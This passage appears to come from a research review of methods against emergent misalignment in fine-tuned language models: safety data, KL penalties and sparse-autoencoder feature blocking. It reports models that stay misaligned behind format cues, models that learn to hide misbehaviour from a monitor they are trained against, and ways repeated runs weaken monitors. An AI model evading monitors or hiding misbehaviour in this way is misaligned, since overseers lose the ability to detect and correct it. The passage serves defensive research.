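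**Adding safety data.** Kaczér and colleagues selected harmless examples that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than the original model did. They left out refusals because these had made the trained models' answers less coherent. The selected data barely affected learning on two harmless tasks, arithmetic with redefined symbols and questions in Faroese. With the 32-billion-weight model, the same 5% reduced emergent misalignment by about 87% on average, less than with the smaller model. Most results come from single runs.

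**Penalising divergence** adds λ × KL(new model, original model) to the training loss. Its effect on task performance depends on how far the task requires the model to depart from its old behaviour. On arithmetic with redefined symbols, models trained with the penalty scored 0% to 1%, compared with 30% to 38% after ordinary training. On the Faroese questions, the penalty raised the score from 41.6% to 44.6%.

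Kaczér and colleagues call the compute added by a KL penalty negligible, but Bach and colleagues measured a 42% increase in training time. An extra forward pass should add about a third, so 42% is more plausible than a negligible increase. Bach and colleagues also found that the penalty barely protected refusals during ordinary fine-tuning. The attack success rate was 33.5% with the penalty and 36.7% without it. A penalty that works against emergent misalignment therefore may not prevent other kinds of damage.

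**Blocking features.** Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features that could both cause misalignment in a normal model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then penalised training only when it moved these features in the harmful direction:

penalty = λ × the average over tokens of Σ max(0, harmful change in the feature)²

At the setting in the table, the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Misalignment gradually returned as training continued over several passes through the data, even with a strong penalty. When the researchers repeated their search, they found new features in the same layer that could also control misalignment.

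### Why developers need a measure they don't train on

If developers add a monitored quantity to the training objective, training can improve that quantity without preserving the behaviour it stands for, as the return of misalignment in the *BLOCK-EM* experiment illustrates.

Suppose training minimises L − ρs, where ρ sets the weight of the safety measure. Under gradient flow,

ds/dt = −∇s·∇L + ρ|∇s|²

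In the two-weight example, ∇L = (0.3, 0.4) and ∇s = (0.5, −0.2). With ρ = 1, s rises at a rate of −0.07 + 0.29 = 0.22, so the alarm doesn't trigger. But a second safety measure s′ with gradient (0.2, 0.5) falls at a rate of 0.26 whatever the value of ρ. The added term doesn't protect s′ because its gradient is at right angles to ∇s. SafeGrad's projection has the same weakness, because it protects only the measure whose gradient it uses.

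Real models can pass standard tests in this way while remaining dangerous elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format resembling the insecure training data. Some models also remained misaligned on prompts with such cues after further training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. Developers who add safety data should therefore test the model on unrelated questions written in the format of the suspect data.

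OpenAI reported in 2025 that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide misbehaviour from that monitor.

Developers can weaken a monitor without adding it to the loss. Suppose it misses 20% of dangerous runs, and a team keeps making small, ineffective changes to a dangerous run until the alarm doesn't go off. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of four attempts passes is 59%. Choosing the checkpoint with the best monitor score has a similar effect. The best of 20 equally safe checkpoints will score about 1.9 standard errors above their average by chance.

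The second measure should use different prompts and, ideally, a different method from the first, such as behavioural tests if the first is a refusal margin. Developers should not use the second measure to compute gradients, choose data, tune settings or select a checkpoint. If they change the run because of its result, they need new prompts for the next independent check.
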